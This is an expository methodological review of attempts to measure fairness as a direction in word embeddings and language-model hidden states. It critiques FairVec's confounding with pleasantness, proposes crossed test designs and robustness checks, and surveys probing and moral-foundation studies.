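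A direction can correlate highly with valence and still capture a second concept. Plisiecki placed 27 emotions on his directions and found that dominance, or the sense of being in control, correlated with valence at 0.96. He then predicted each emotion's dominance from its valence. Anger (+0.06) and annoyance (+0.10) scored higher than predicted, while fear (−0.04) and nervousness (−0.08) scored lower. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that angry people tend to confront a threat and frightened people tend to avoid it.

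The same procedure could work for fairness, by predicting the composite's scores from a measure of valence and testing whether the remainder still separates fair from unfair sentences. The valence measure would have to be accurate. If the composite were pure valence and the measure had a reliability of 0.6, the subtraction would remove only 60 per cent of the valence from the scores. The other 40 per cent would still separate fair from unfair sentences and look like evidence of fairness. Ratings from a large group of people would therefore be safer than VADER.

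### What the test sentences contain

Even with accurate ratings, the 200 test sentences would be a poor basis for this analysis, because almost none of them describe events that are fair but unpleasant, or unfair but pleasant. The preprint lists "The woman picnicked with the man", "The nurse snuggled the baby" and "The workers savoured the food" as fair. These events are pleasant, but it is hard to say what is fair about them. It also lists "The lady rejected the man" as unfair, although she presumably had every right to reject him.

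Many sentences in the list are extreme or repetitive. At least twelve of the unfair ones use the verb "killed", and at least eight of the fair ones use "thanked". "Picnic", "snuggle" and "serenade" also appear among the Dos that Jentzsch and colleagues chose for their nearness to positive words, so the sentences' pleasantness may come from that verb list.

A few sentences concern fairness in the everyday sense, including "The professor cheated the students" and "The lawyer bribed the judge". The bribe is probably the closest example in the list to an unfair act that is pleasant for the people involved. None of the fair sentences describes a deserved punishment or a justified refusal.

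Someone who sorted the sentences by pleasantness instead of fairness would get most of them right. To measure this overlap, new volunteers could mark each sentence as pleasant or unpleasant. If their answers matched the fairness labels on 190 of the 200 sentences, a measure of pleasantness alone could reach 95 per cent accuracy, and only the other ten sentences would distinguish it from a measure of fairness. The original volunteers' unanimous agreement doesn't address this concern, since nobody would call a pleasant event such as a picnic unfair.

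### A crossed test

A better test would vary fairness and pleasantness independently. That requires four kinds of sentence, as in this set about a race:

| | Pleasant for the runner | Unpleasant for the runner |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | The judges honoured the runner who had followed the rules | The judges banned the runner who had broken the rules |
| Unfair | The judges honoured the runner who had broken the rules | The judges banned the runner who had followed the rules |

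Each verb and each ending occurs once in a fair sentence and once in an unfair one, so neither the verb nor the ending alone shows whether a sentence is fair. A method that adds up word vectors, as FairVec does for sentences, can't pass this test, because the two fair sentences together contain the same words as the two unfair ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total dot product with any direction.

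Two differences summarise the results. The fairness effect is the average score of the fair sentences minus that of the unfair ones, and the pleasantness effect is the average score of the pleasant sentences minus that of the unpleasant ones. The invented scores below show what to expect if a direction measures only fairness, only pleasantness, or a mixture with three parts pleasantness to one part fairness:

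| | Only fairness | Only pleasantness | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honoured after following the rules | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Banned after breaking the rules | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Honoured after breaking the rules | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Banned after following the rules | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| **Fairness effect** | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **Pleasantness effect** | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The three directions agree with one another on the runner who followed the rules, both when the judges honoured her and when they banned her. Nearly all of the 200 sentences are like this, either fair and pleasant or unfair and unpleasant, so any of the three directions could score high accuracy on them. Accuracy on the crossed sentences can't distinguish the pleasantness direction from the mixture, because both get exactly half of them right. Only the fairness effect shows that the mixture contains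 some information about fairness. A mixture seems the most likely result for a sentence encoder, which can take account of how words combine, but neither fairness study ran such a test.

One set of four sentences proves little, so a proper test would need dozens of sets about wages, exams, rents and other subjects. The hardest sentences to write describe outcomes that are unfair but pleasant. If a landlord returns the deposit of a tenant who wrecked the flat, readers may see generosity instead of unfairness. It helps to choose something that only one person can have, such as a prize or a job, because an undeserved gain then means someone else loses out.

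*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) used a crossed design to test whether language models confuse different kinds of goodness. The researchers took 17 actions, ranging from very immoral to very moral, and wrote each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. One group of people rated the 68 sentences for morality and another rated them for grammar. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.05. The sentences in a fairness test likewise need separate ratings for fairness and pleasantness, because the test author's opinion that a sentence is fair but unpleasant isn't enough.

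Several models with downloadable weights were much worse than people at rating morality and grammar independently. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two ratings correlated at 0.46. The model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. Moral content affected the grammar ratings, but grammatical errors barely affected the moral ratings. Cho and colleagues also put objects of different prices in the background of the same actions, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated more strongly with its moral ratings (0.73) than with the actual prices (0.24).

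A model that lets a moral judgement affect the price of a watch could easily confuse fairness with pleasantness, since these are much closer in meaning than morality and price. But Cho and colleagues report that sentiment doesn't explain the link between moral and economic ratings, so models can confuse kinds of goodness for reasons other than valence. A fairness direction that passed the crossed test might therefore still be measuring moral goodness in general. One could check for this by adding acts that are wrong but not unfair, such as cruelty to oneself or the pointless destruction of a forest.

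### Building the direction from crossed examples

Researchers could also use crossed sentences to build a fairness direction, by subtracting the average embedding of the unfair sentences from that of the fair ones. The result should contain little valence, because each group has as many pleasant sentences as unpleasant ones. The researchers would then test the direction on sentence sets about other subjects.

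In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues tried something similar with the political labels "left" and "right", which combine several disagreements. They separated four of these: equality or markets, internationalism or nationalism, liberty or authority, and progress or tradition. They produced a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement for each topic and used a model's hidden states for these statements to find a direction for each disagreement. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a single left–right scale. It did reasonably well on new statements of the same kind but worse on questions from existing political tests, where the classifiers for the separate disagreements remained accurate. Separating fairness from pleasantness might likewise help a fairness direction work on new kinds of text.

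Hu and colleagues also found that the overlap between concepts depends on the layer. In one Llama model, the directions for economic equality (a left-leaning idea) and civil authority (a right-leaning one) correlated at 0.85 at layer 8 but −0.17 at layer 28. The change probably comes from the model's own processing rather than from their method, which they credit with separating the concepts, because they used the same method at both layers. At layer 8, the two directions may have reflected something other than politics. A fairness direction could likewise reflect mostly valence at one layer and much less at another, so the crossed test has to use the layer that will supply the scores.

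## Checking that the score survives a change of wording, model or language

A direction could pass the crossed test with one set of factor words and fail it with another set that means nearly the same. Its scores would then depend partly on the builder's arbitrary choice of words. The encoder, its training text and the language can affect the scores in the same way, and each such dependence makes them less reliable. Each source of variation needs its own test, because a score can stay stable when the encoder changes and still depend heavily on one word.

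### One word in FairVec

Izzidien replaced "joy" with "joyous" in FairVec and scored the 188 verbs again. The F1 score rose from 0.957 to 0.97. The new wording corrected four verbs ("destroy", "nuzzle", "schmooze" and "unbend") but wrongly moved "care" to the unfair side. If each of these five changes had been equally likely to be a correction or an error, a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen 37.5 per cent of the time, so this is not good evidence that "joyous" is more accurate.

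The order of the verbs changed much more. The table ranks some of them from the unfair end:

| Verb | Rank with "joy" | Rank with "joyous" |
|---|---|---|
| gangrene | 1 | 3 |
| callous | 2 | 8 |
| torture | 3 | 2 |
| rape | 4 | 1 |
| rearrest | 7 | Outside the lowest 15 |
| poison | 10 | 4 |
| murder | 14 | 5 |
| rot | Outside the lowest 15 | 6 |

Izzidien found the new order more intuitive, and most people would agree that murder is worse than being callous. But if researchers try several wordings and keep the one that gives the most sensible results, they have fitted the measure to the test verbs, so the result needs to be checked on other verbs.

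Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Eleven verbs score among the lowest 15 with both wordings, and the rank correlation between their two rankings is only 0.32. The correlation for all 188 verbs would be higher, because these eleven have similar scores.

F1 can't detect changes of order within the Dos or the Don'ts, because it depends only on which side of zero each verb falls. Reversing the order of all the Don'ts would make the worst verb the mildest but leave F1 the same. A rank correlation over the whole list is also a poor test of order within the groups. If every Do scores above every Don't, reversing the order within both groups still leaves a correlation of about 0.5, so it is better to calculate rank agreement separately for each group.

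Versions with the same F1 score can also make different kinds of error. When Izzidien replaced "responsibility" with "dutiful", F1 was again 0.97, with five errors. All five errors with "joyous" were Dos on the unfair side, but four of the five with "dutiful" were Don'ts on the fair side, which is worse for someone who wants to find unfair conduct. He also tried "accountable" and gives its F1 score as 0.97, but the printed table has the same counts as the original FairVec, which give 0.957. Either the score or the table is presumably wrong, so the effect of "accountable" is unknown.

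### Word lists in bias research

Researchers who measure social bias in embeddings also build directions from lists of seed words. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 seed lists from 18 papers. In one test, they measured how close several published lists of female words were to a list of unpleasant words, using embeddings trained on book reviews. The lists gave consistent results for reviews of romance novels but very different results for reviews of history and biography. A researcher comparing the two genres could therefore reach a different conclusion with a different list.

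Earlier work found that the frequency and part of speech of the seed words also affect the results. This may affect "joyous" minus "pain", which subtracts a noun from an adjective. The difference probably includes some grammar as well as emotion. Using two adjectives, as in "joyful" minus "painful", would avoid this.

They also found that how the words are paired can matter. They looked for the main direction among the differences between paired words. With pairs such as "man" and "woman", one direction clearly dominated, but it disappeared when they shuffled the pairs. With words for social class, the shuffled pairs produced a more dominant direction than the intended pairs, such as "richest" and "poorest".

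Pairing can't affect a plain sum like FairVec, because the same words are added and subtracted either way:

(responsibility − irresponsibility) + (joy − pain) = (responsibility − pain) + (joy − irresponsibility)

It matters if the builder first scales each difference to the same length. Antoniak and Mimno recommend documenting the reasons for each list and comparing it with alternatives.

### "Not responsible" and "irresponsible"

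In an experiment with the encoder USE, Izzidien and Stillwell found that "responsible" had a similarity of 0.89 with "not responsible" but only 0.65 with "irresponsible". Adding "not" moved the embedding much less than switching to the antonym. The gap is wider than in the later published study, perhaps because the versions of USE differed. With this gap, a factor built with "not" would have 44 per cent less weight than one built with an antonym, compared with about a fifth less in the published study.

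The word "not" also changes what the public-benefit factor measures. Its scale runs from benefit to no benefit, while the personal-benefit scale runs from benefit to harm. A card game, for example, is not beneficial to society but does no harm. Replacing the negative end of the public-benefit scale with "it was harmful to society" and comparing the rankings would show how much this wording matters.

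Some of the gap in similarity reflects a real difference in meaning rather than an encoder error. "Not responsible" can mean "blameless", as in a driver who is not responsible for an accident, but "irresponsible" does not have that meaning.

Negation in the texts themselves may be a bigger problem. If an encoder largely ignores "not", it will score "The manager did not cheat the staff" as a description of cheating. The 200 test sentences contain no such negations, so this error would not affect the accuracy figures. A simple test is to negate every sentence and check that the unfair ones score higher than before and the fair ones lower. The scores need not all change sign, since not cheating people is only a minimum of fairness.

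### What distorts cosine similarity

Some influences on cosine similarity have little to do with meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few very large coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions, dominate cosine similarity in models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa. These coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11, pairs of tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99. Pairs of tokens elsewhere still averaged 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa.

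An invented example shows the problem and two common remedies. Suppose the first coordinate depends mostly on whether a text ends with a full stop, and the second records fairness:

| Text | Raw | Centred | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, full stop | (12, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Fair, no full stop | (8, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Unfair, full stop | (12, −1) | (2, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Unfair, no full stop | (8, −1) | (−2, −1) | (−1, −1) |

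With the raw vectors, every pair of texts has a cosine above 0.96, whether or not they are equally fair. Centring subtracts the average vector, (10, 0). This removes the misleading similarity, but punctuation still affects the cosine more than fairness does. The fair text with a full stop has a cosine of 0.6 with the unfair text that has one and −0.6 with the fair text that doesn't. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which makes both cosines 0, so punctuation and fairness count equally.

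Both remedies have drawbacks. Standardising enlarges coordinates that barely vary, including any that contain only noise. Centring moves the zero of the scale to the average of whichever texts the builder uses. If those texts are all complaints about unfair treatment, roughly half of them will get positive scores and count as fair. The average should therefore come from a fixed, balanced set of texts.

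Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, offers a quick way to check an encoder for this problem by measuring the share of total variance that belongs to its most variable coordinate. Parupudi compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders. In the nine encoders where this share was above 1 per cent, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation with the correct answers. In the other ten, the gain was only 0.001. Removing the dominant directions mostly restored cosine's performance.

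Most of the encoders trained specifically to compare texts did not have the problem, though E5-Mistral did. The raw hidden states of ordinary language models are riskier. Parupudi tested similarity between pairs of texts, not scores along a direction, so the 1 per cent threshold is only a guide here. If an encoder exceeds it, the builder could repeat the scoring with a rank-based measure, which compares the order of the coordinates instead of their sizes.

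Word frequency also affects cosine similarity. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs of uses in which a word had the same meaning. Controlling for the word's number of senses and other properties, it found that similarity fell by about 0.01 each time the word's frequency doubled. A word a thousand times as common would therefore have a similarity about 0.1 lower. This difference is nearly as large as FairVec's average score for the Dos, so an effect of this size could change how common verbs rank relative to rare ones. Correlating the scores with frequency within each group of verbs is an easy way to check.

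Izzidien also mentions the problem of hubs, which are vectors close to an unusually large number of others. If a factor word is a hub, many unrelated texts will seem related to it. One can look for hubs by listing the ten nearest neighbours of every word in a vocabulary. A word appears on ten of these lists on average, so one that appears on several hundred is a poor choice for a factor.

### Scales that training leaves open

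A more basic objection is that training doesn't determine the cosine similarities of some embeddings. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for simple recommendation models, which learn a vector for each user and each item. These models predict how much a user likes an item from the dot product of the two vectors.

Suppose two films are at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user is at (2, 4). The user's dot products with the films are 6 and −2, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every film by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 3 moves the films to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (0.67, 4). The dot products are still 6 and −2, so the model's predictions haven't changed, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8.

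Whether this can happen depends on how training penalises large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the dot products, training does not favour one scale over another. If it applies to the user vectors and item vectors separately, the cosines are unique, although they may not be the most meaningful. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their proofs cover only linear models.

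*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from the training, not from the cosine. If training keeps every item vector at length 1, the model can't freely stretch a coordinate, because that would generally change the vectors' lengths. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because cosine similarity already ignores length, so the films in the example would still have a cosine of 0.8.

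The objection therefore applies more to GloVe than to many modern sentence encoders, which use vectors of length 1 during training. GloVe fits dot products between two sets of vectors, one for words and one for their contexts, so its training goal leaves the same freedom. But GloVe treats the two sets alike, which probably limits how far their scales can drift apart. It is still worth training GloVe from several random starting points to check whether FairVec ranks the verbs the same way each time.

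### The text behind the vectors

A direction also depends on the values in the text the embeddings come from. Izzidien and Stillwell give the example of texts that describe hurting people because of their skin colour as "responsible". In these texts, "responsible" would appear near words for this violence, so the responsibility factor would give the violence a higher score.

The composite score could hide the change. Suppose an attack scores −0.2 on each of five equally weighted factors, for an average of −0.2. If the racist texts raise its responsibility score to 0.4, the average becomes −0.08. The attack still counts as unfair, so accuracy doesn't change, but it now looks milder than many trivial offences. Checking each factor's scores separately would reveal the problem.

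Izzidien and Stillwell propose adding a golden rule test to check whether the attackers would accept the same treatment themselves. This might help, but if the answer comes from embeddings of the same texts, it could contain the same prejudice. Comparing the score with human ratings and with embeddings from other sources would be a more independent check.

FairVec's F1 score hardly changed with the Google News embeddings, but "nuzzle" was the only verb that both versions got wrong. Izzidien doesn't report how well the two rankings agreed. The embeddings differed in both training text and training method, so either could explain any difference between the rankings. Only training the same method on both collections of text would separate the two effects.

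Embeddings trained on small collections are even less stable. To measure this, Antoniak and Mimno drew 20 random samples of the documents in each collection and trained new embeddings on each sample. Someone building a fairness direction from one company's emails could do the same to see which results persist across samples.

### From English to Chinese

In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether moral directions in the language model Llama 3.1 carry over between English and Chinese. They had another model write 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese sentences around moral words from published dictionaries in each language. They then trained linear probes to recognise the virtue and the vice of each moral foundation in one language and tested them in the other.

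Probes for the virtue of fairness transferred better from Chinese to English than from English to Chinese. Probes for the opposing vice, which includes cheating and injustice, transferred poorly both ways. The two ends of a fair–unfair direction may therefore not transfer equally well.

The researchers suggest that unfairness is mainly about broken rules in English and perhaps about relationships and loss of face in Chinese. Their examples fit this only loosely. One English sentence describes someone arguing for different pay, while a Chinese one describes someone who praises colleagues but belittles them behind their backs. These are different kinds of conduct, so a probe could fail to transfer even if the model represented each kind identically in both languages. The larger number of Chinese sentences may also have helped the Chinese probes, although it can't explain why English probes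 did better on the virtues of authority and sanctity.

Scoring the same sentences in both languages would be a better test of the direction. Bilingual readers should check the translations, and people in each language should rate the sentences for fairness. If both groups rank the sentences alike but the scores rank them differently, the measure is unreliable. If the groups also disagree, the scores may reflect a real difference in what people consider fair. In the 19-country questionnaire by Atari and colleagues, the relation between equality and proportionality varied considerably between countries, which makes such a difference plausible.

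### A worked protocol

These checks can be combined into one procedure:

1. Before scoring any texts, write three wordings for each factor. Responsibility could use "it was very responsible", "it was conscientious" and "they did their duty", each with its own opposite. With five factors, this gives 3⁵ = 243 composites from only 30 embeddings.
2. Score every text with all 243 composites. Report each text's median score, its range and the share of composites that call it fair.
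3. Calculate the rank correlations between composites, separately for the fair and the unfair texts.
4. Draw a new set of texts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the accuracy. Do this a thousand times and report the middle 95 per cent of the results. Refit any fitted weights each time, since they are often unstable.
5. Repeat the procedure with another encoder and, if the measure will have to work in another language, with translated texts.

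The composite classified 81.5 per cent of Izzidien and colleagues' 200 sentences correctly with USE. Resampling the sentences individually would give a range of about 76 to 87 per cent, but this is too narrow because many of them share a verb and are likely to be classified correctly or incorrectly together. It is better to resample sentences that share a verb, such as "killed", as a block, and to do the same with each set of four sentences in a crossed test.

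The table shows invented scores for five unfair acts under three of the 243 composites:

| Text | Composite 1 | Composite 2 | Composite 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer withheld the wages | −0.30 | −0.22 | −0.28 | 0.08 |
| The council ignored the appeal | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.24 | 0.09 |
| The clerk insulted the customer | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| The manager gave a friend the bonus | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
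| The teacher graded one pupil more harshly | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Composite 2 ranks the situations differently from composites 1 and 3, which a check of accuracy alone would miss because 14 of the 15 scores are on the correct side of zero. Its rank correlations with composites 1 and 3 are only 0.2 and 0.1, while those two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. A complaints office that dealt with the lowest score first would start with the wages under composites 1 and 3, but with the insult under composite 2. The builder should find out which factor's wording caused the change before using any of these rankings.

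Averaging across wordings makes the scores more consistent. If k versions have equal spread and an average correlation of r with one another, the reliability of their average is:

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.4, averaging three versions gives a reliability of 0.67, and averaging ten gives 0.87. This formula counts everything the versions share as part of what is being measured, including any bias they share towards pleasant events, so the builder should run the crossed test again on the averaged direction.

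## Looking for the parts of fairness inside large language models

Averaging over many wordings makes a composite more reliable, but people still choose its parts, and a language model may organise fairness differently. To check this, researchers derive directions from how models process many example texts, then compare them with one another.

### A single moral direction in BERT

An early study of this kind, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), looked for one direction that separates right from wrong. The researchers turned actions into questions such as "Should I lie?", computed their embeddings with a version of BERT, and took the first principal component of these embeddings as the moral direction. An action's score is the dot product of its embedding with this direction, scaled so that "killing people" gets −1.

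The scores had correlations of 0.78 and 0.79 with yes-or-no answers to the same questions from 29 students and 234 online participants. The scores also depended somewhat on context, since "killing time" scored 0.4. But "helping old people" scored only 0.1 and "greeting my friend" scored 0.8, although people approved of both about equally. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, the same as "stealing a friend's girlfriend".

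The first component accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation between actions. The researchers had based their choice of actions on a list by Jentzsch and colleagues of verbs that lie near pleasant or unpleasant words. With random verbs, the share fell to about 15 per cent, and the scores correlated at most moderately with people's answers. The analysis therefore seems to have recovered a contrast that was already in the verb list. Even with the chosen verbs, Schramowski and colleagues found no clear single direction in the embeddings of the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Izzidien and colleagues later used for fairness.

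### A map of fair and unfair sentences

Fitz looked for fairness in particular. He applied the five-factor sum of Izzidien and colleagues to OpenAI embeddings and drew a map of the sentences with Mapper, a method from topology (the mathematical study of shape). It has four steps:

1. Score each sentence by its projection onto the fairness vector.
2. Divide the range of scores into overlapping intervals.
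3. Within each interval, group the sentences whose full embeddings are close together.
4. Draw each group as a dot, and join two dots with a line if the groups share a sentence. Groups from neighbouring intervals can share sentences because the intervals overlap.

The map had a region of fair sentences and a region of unfair ones, connected only through one cluster of ambiguous sentences. Fitz concluded that the model had developed a representation of fairness during training.

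Some of this separation comes from the method. Suppose the scores run from −0.3 to 0.3, and the intervals are −0.3 to −0.05, −0.15 to 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.3. A sentence at −0.2 and another at 0.2 fall into intervals that don't overlap, so they can't belong to the same dot and no line can join their dots directly, even if their full embeddings are almost identical. Colouring the dots by score will therefore give a map with a dark end and a bright end for any direction, even a random one. The connection between the ends will also be thin if few sentences score near the middle, which is likely when nearly all are clearly fair or clearly unfair.

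Fitz coloured a second copy of the map by human labels, and it looked similar to the first. The method doesn't guarantee this agreement, so it is evidence that the score separates the sentences, though an accuracy figure would have been more precise. He reports no comparison with a random direction or a pleasantness direction. He argues that an untrained model would almost never produce such a separation, but he did not test one.

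### Directions from many examples

Newer studies mostly use hidden states. One of the two common ways to get a direction from these states is the difference of means, which is the average hidden state of texts that have some feature minus the average for texts that lack it. This extends the subtraction of "harmful" from "beneficial" to hundreds of texts.

The other way is to train a linear probe. It learns a list of weights w and a constant b so that, for a hidden state h,

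probability of the feature = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

is close to 1 for texts with the feature and close to 0 for the rest. The weights w then serve as the direction.

The two methods can give different directions because a probe relies less on numbers that vary for reasons other than fairness. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and both are on average 1 higher for texts about fairness than for neutral texts. The difference of means is then (1, 1). If the first number has a standard deviation of 2 within each group and the second has a standard deviation of 1, the best probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives (0.25, 1). The cosine between the two directions is 0.86.

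The choice of texts to contrast matters at least as much as the method:

| Study | Contrast | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The virtue of fairness against the opposing vice | The text describes fair conduct, not unfair conduct |
| *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* | Scenarios about fairness against scenarios about social norms or other foundations | The text is about fairness and not another subject |
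| Reblitz-Richardson | Sentences about fairness against neutral sentences | The text is about fairness and not morally neutral |

Only the contrast between virtue and vice gives a scale from unfair to fair. The other two directions detect only whether a text is about fairness.

Hu and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences with the same opening and different endings. In one pair, the speaker either volunteers to help at an animal shelter or ignores the animals there. The difference of means between such endings probably contains a lot of pleasantness. But the researchers also trained a probe to distinguish ten classes, the virtue and the vice of each of five foundations, and it was 65.6 per cent accurate at the best layer. A probe that detected only pleasantness could tell virtues from vices but would have to guess the foundation, so it would be right about 20 per cent of the time if the classes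 were equally common.

The hidden states therefore contain information that distinguishes the foundations. Some of it may just be vocabulary, because the researchers built the sentences around dictionary words for each foundation. A probe could detect fairness from a word such as "justice" without any information about who treated whom fairly.

### From written scenarios to Reddit posts

Testing a direction on text from another source can show whether it depends on the wording of its examples. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* does this with 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The researchers used a language model to expand 130 published one-sentence scenarios to 1,325, with more than 200 for each of five foundations and for social norms. At every layer, they computed a direction for each foundation as a difference of means, using the hidden state of the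 last token. Then they projected Reddit posts onto these directions and compared posts that people had labelled with a foundation to posts without moral content.

They measured the gap between two groups of posts with a standardised Wasserstein distance. If the groups are the same size, this amounts to sorting each group by score, pairing posts of the same rank, and averaging the gaps within pairs. Dividing by the typical spread within a group expresses the result in standard deviations.

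In the seven base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, the distances ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest average, 0.59. In that model, a randomly chosen post about a foundation outscored a randomly chosen comparison post about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The difference between groups is real but far too small to classify individual posts reliably.

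Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because for each model and foundation the researchers report the layer with the largest separation among those where the difference had the expected sign. With dozens of layers to choose from, a weak direction can look strong in one of them by chance.

Fairness was one of the less stable foundations. In Qwen2.5-7B, fairness posts scored higher than posts without moral content at every layer, and the gap grew towards the final layers. In three of the four Llama models, fairness posts scored lower at some layers. In the smaller Llama base model, this happened even where the separation was greatest. Only the instruction-trained Llama with 70 billion parameters gave the expected pattern for all five foundations.

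The earlier impression that fairness is clear in Qwen and weak in Llama therefore needs qualifying. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 also had frequent reversals across several foundations. A larger model doesn't guarantee a more usable direction. Someone who derives a direction from scenarios without checking it on other text could get reversed scores.

Instruction training seemed to help in Llama. Averaged over the five foundations, the share of layers with a reversal fell from 33 to 4 per cent in the smaller model and from 25 to 3 per cent in the larger. The base models already had the directions, but instruction training changed how large and consistent the separation was. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the separation for every foundation.

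The researchers also checked whether pleasantness could explain the directions. VADER, the sentiment tool from the earlier fairness studies, gave the fairness scenarios an average score of 0.04 and the social-norm scenarios 0.01. This suggests that the contrast isn't simply between negative and neutral wording. But the scenarios describe violations such as cheating, which most readers would find unpleasant, so an average near zero may just reflect gaps in VADER's dictionary.

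### Which foundations lie near fairness

In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. This is surprising because Moral Foundations Theory traditionally groups fairness with care, as concerns that protect individuals, and authority with loyalty and sanctity, as concerns that hold communities together.

The researchers suggest that training may have brought fairness and authority closer together by rewarding compliant behaviour. A simpler possibility is that people use similar language about cheating and disobedience, since both involve breaking rules. In either case, the closeness of fairness and authority doesn't show that authority is part of fairness, just as the closeness of "doctor" and "lawyer" doesn't make one part of the other.

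### Smaller units within a direction

The same paper also looks for more specific features that make up each foundation. It uses sparse autoencoders to write each hidden state as a sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction in the autoencoder's dictionary, each f is the strength of the corresponding feature in the current text, and b is a constant vector. One dictionary for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has about 131,000 features, of which only 64 are active for any one token.

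For each foundation, the researchers kept the ten features whose directions were most similar to the difference between that foundation and social norms. They searched 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most strongly. GPT-5.1 then described what the passages had in common, and people checked the descriptions. The model was instructed to assign a moral foundation only when the evidence was strong.

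Care produced the clearest results. In the instruction-trained Llama model, one feature responded to descriptions of physical suffering and another to emotional distress, which are plausible parts of care. For fairness, one example was a Qwen2.5-7B feature for corporate responsibility and business ethics. People argue about fairness in business, but merit or equality would be better candidates for parts of fairness. Across the four models the researchers examined this way, care and authority had the most features with confident moral descriptions.

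Choosing the ten closest features from such a large dictionary would produce some similarity by chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best ten of 131,000 random directions would have an average cosine of about 0.06 with any given vector. The paper includes a random baseline for this reason, and the features in the Llama models were clearly above it at every layer examined. But ten features can each resemble a direction without being enough to rebuild it. Testing whether these are enough would require calculating the share of the fairness direction that they explain together.

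### Six probes in one small model

Reblitz-Richardson measured in more detail how moral directions relate, mostly in OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. The study covers six foundations, with liberty as the sixth. Each foundation has 40 pairs of sentences, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the hidden states of all tokens, then trained a separate probe for each foundation on 32 of its pairs and tested it on the other eight.

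Every probe reached 100 per cent accuracy at one or more layers. With only 16 test sentences per foundation, a perfect result is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent. Unlike Fitz's study, this one also tested probes on the untrained model. Their accuracy was 51 per cent, practically chance, and the six directions were almost at right angles. After 5,000 training steps, accuracy was 97 per cent, so the probes must depend on something the model had learned.

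These are the cosines between the fairness direction and the other five:

| | Care | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Layer 15 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Fairness is again slightly closer to authority than to care. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of the theory's two groups, but the test had little chance of finding any. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10.

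The study also reports that the six directions have five effective dimensions, meaning that five principal components are needed to account for at least 90 per cent of their variation. The analysis first subtracts the average direction, which leaves at most five dimensions for any six vectors, and six random vectors would also give five. The result therefore shows only that the foundations haven't collapsed into one or two directions.

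Finally, a probe can read the foundations from the hidden states even though the hidden states aren't organised by them. When Reblitz-Richardson let an algorithm sort the moral sentences into groups without using the labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations. Agreement peaked at 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. (This test used the larger OLMo-2 7B.)

### How stable is the fairness direction?

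Each probe in the smaller model has 2,049 adjustable numbers but was trained on only 64 sentences, so many different sets of weights would classify those sentences perfectly. Reblitz-Richardson therefore resampled the 32 training pairs 200 times, allowing repeats, and trained a new probe each time. From layer 6 onwards, the new fairness directions had an average cosine of 0.80 to 0.83 with the original. A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, so the direction is recognisable but imprecise. In OLMo-2 7B, fairness was the least stable foundation, with an average cosine above 0.8 at only 7 of 32 layers.

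The results also depended on the method for finding directions. For the same foundation, the difference-of-means direction and the probe direction had a cosine of only 0.67 to 0.72. Differences of means also made the foundations look more alike, with an average cosine between foundations of 0.41 at the first layer, compared with 0.22 for probes.

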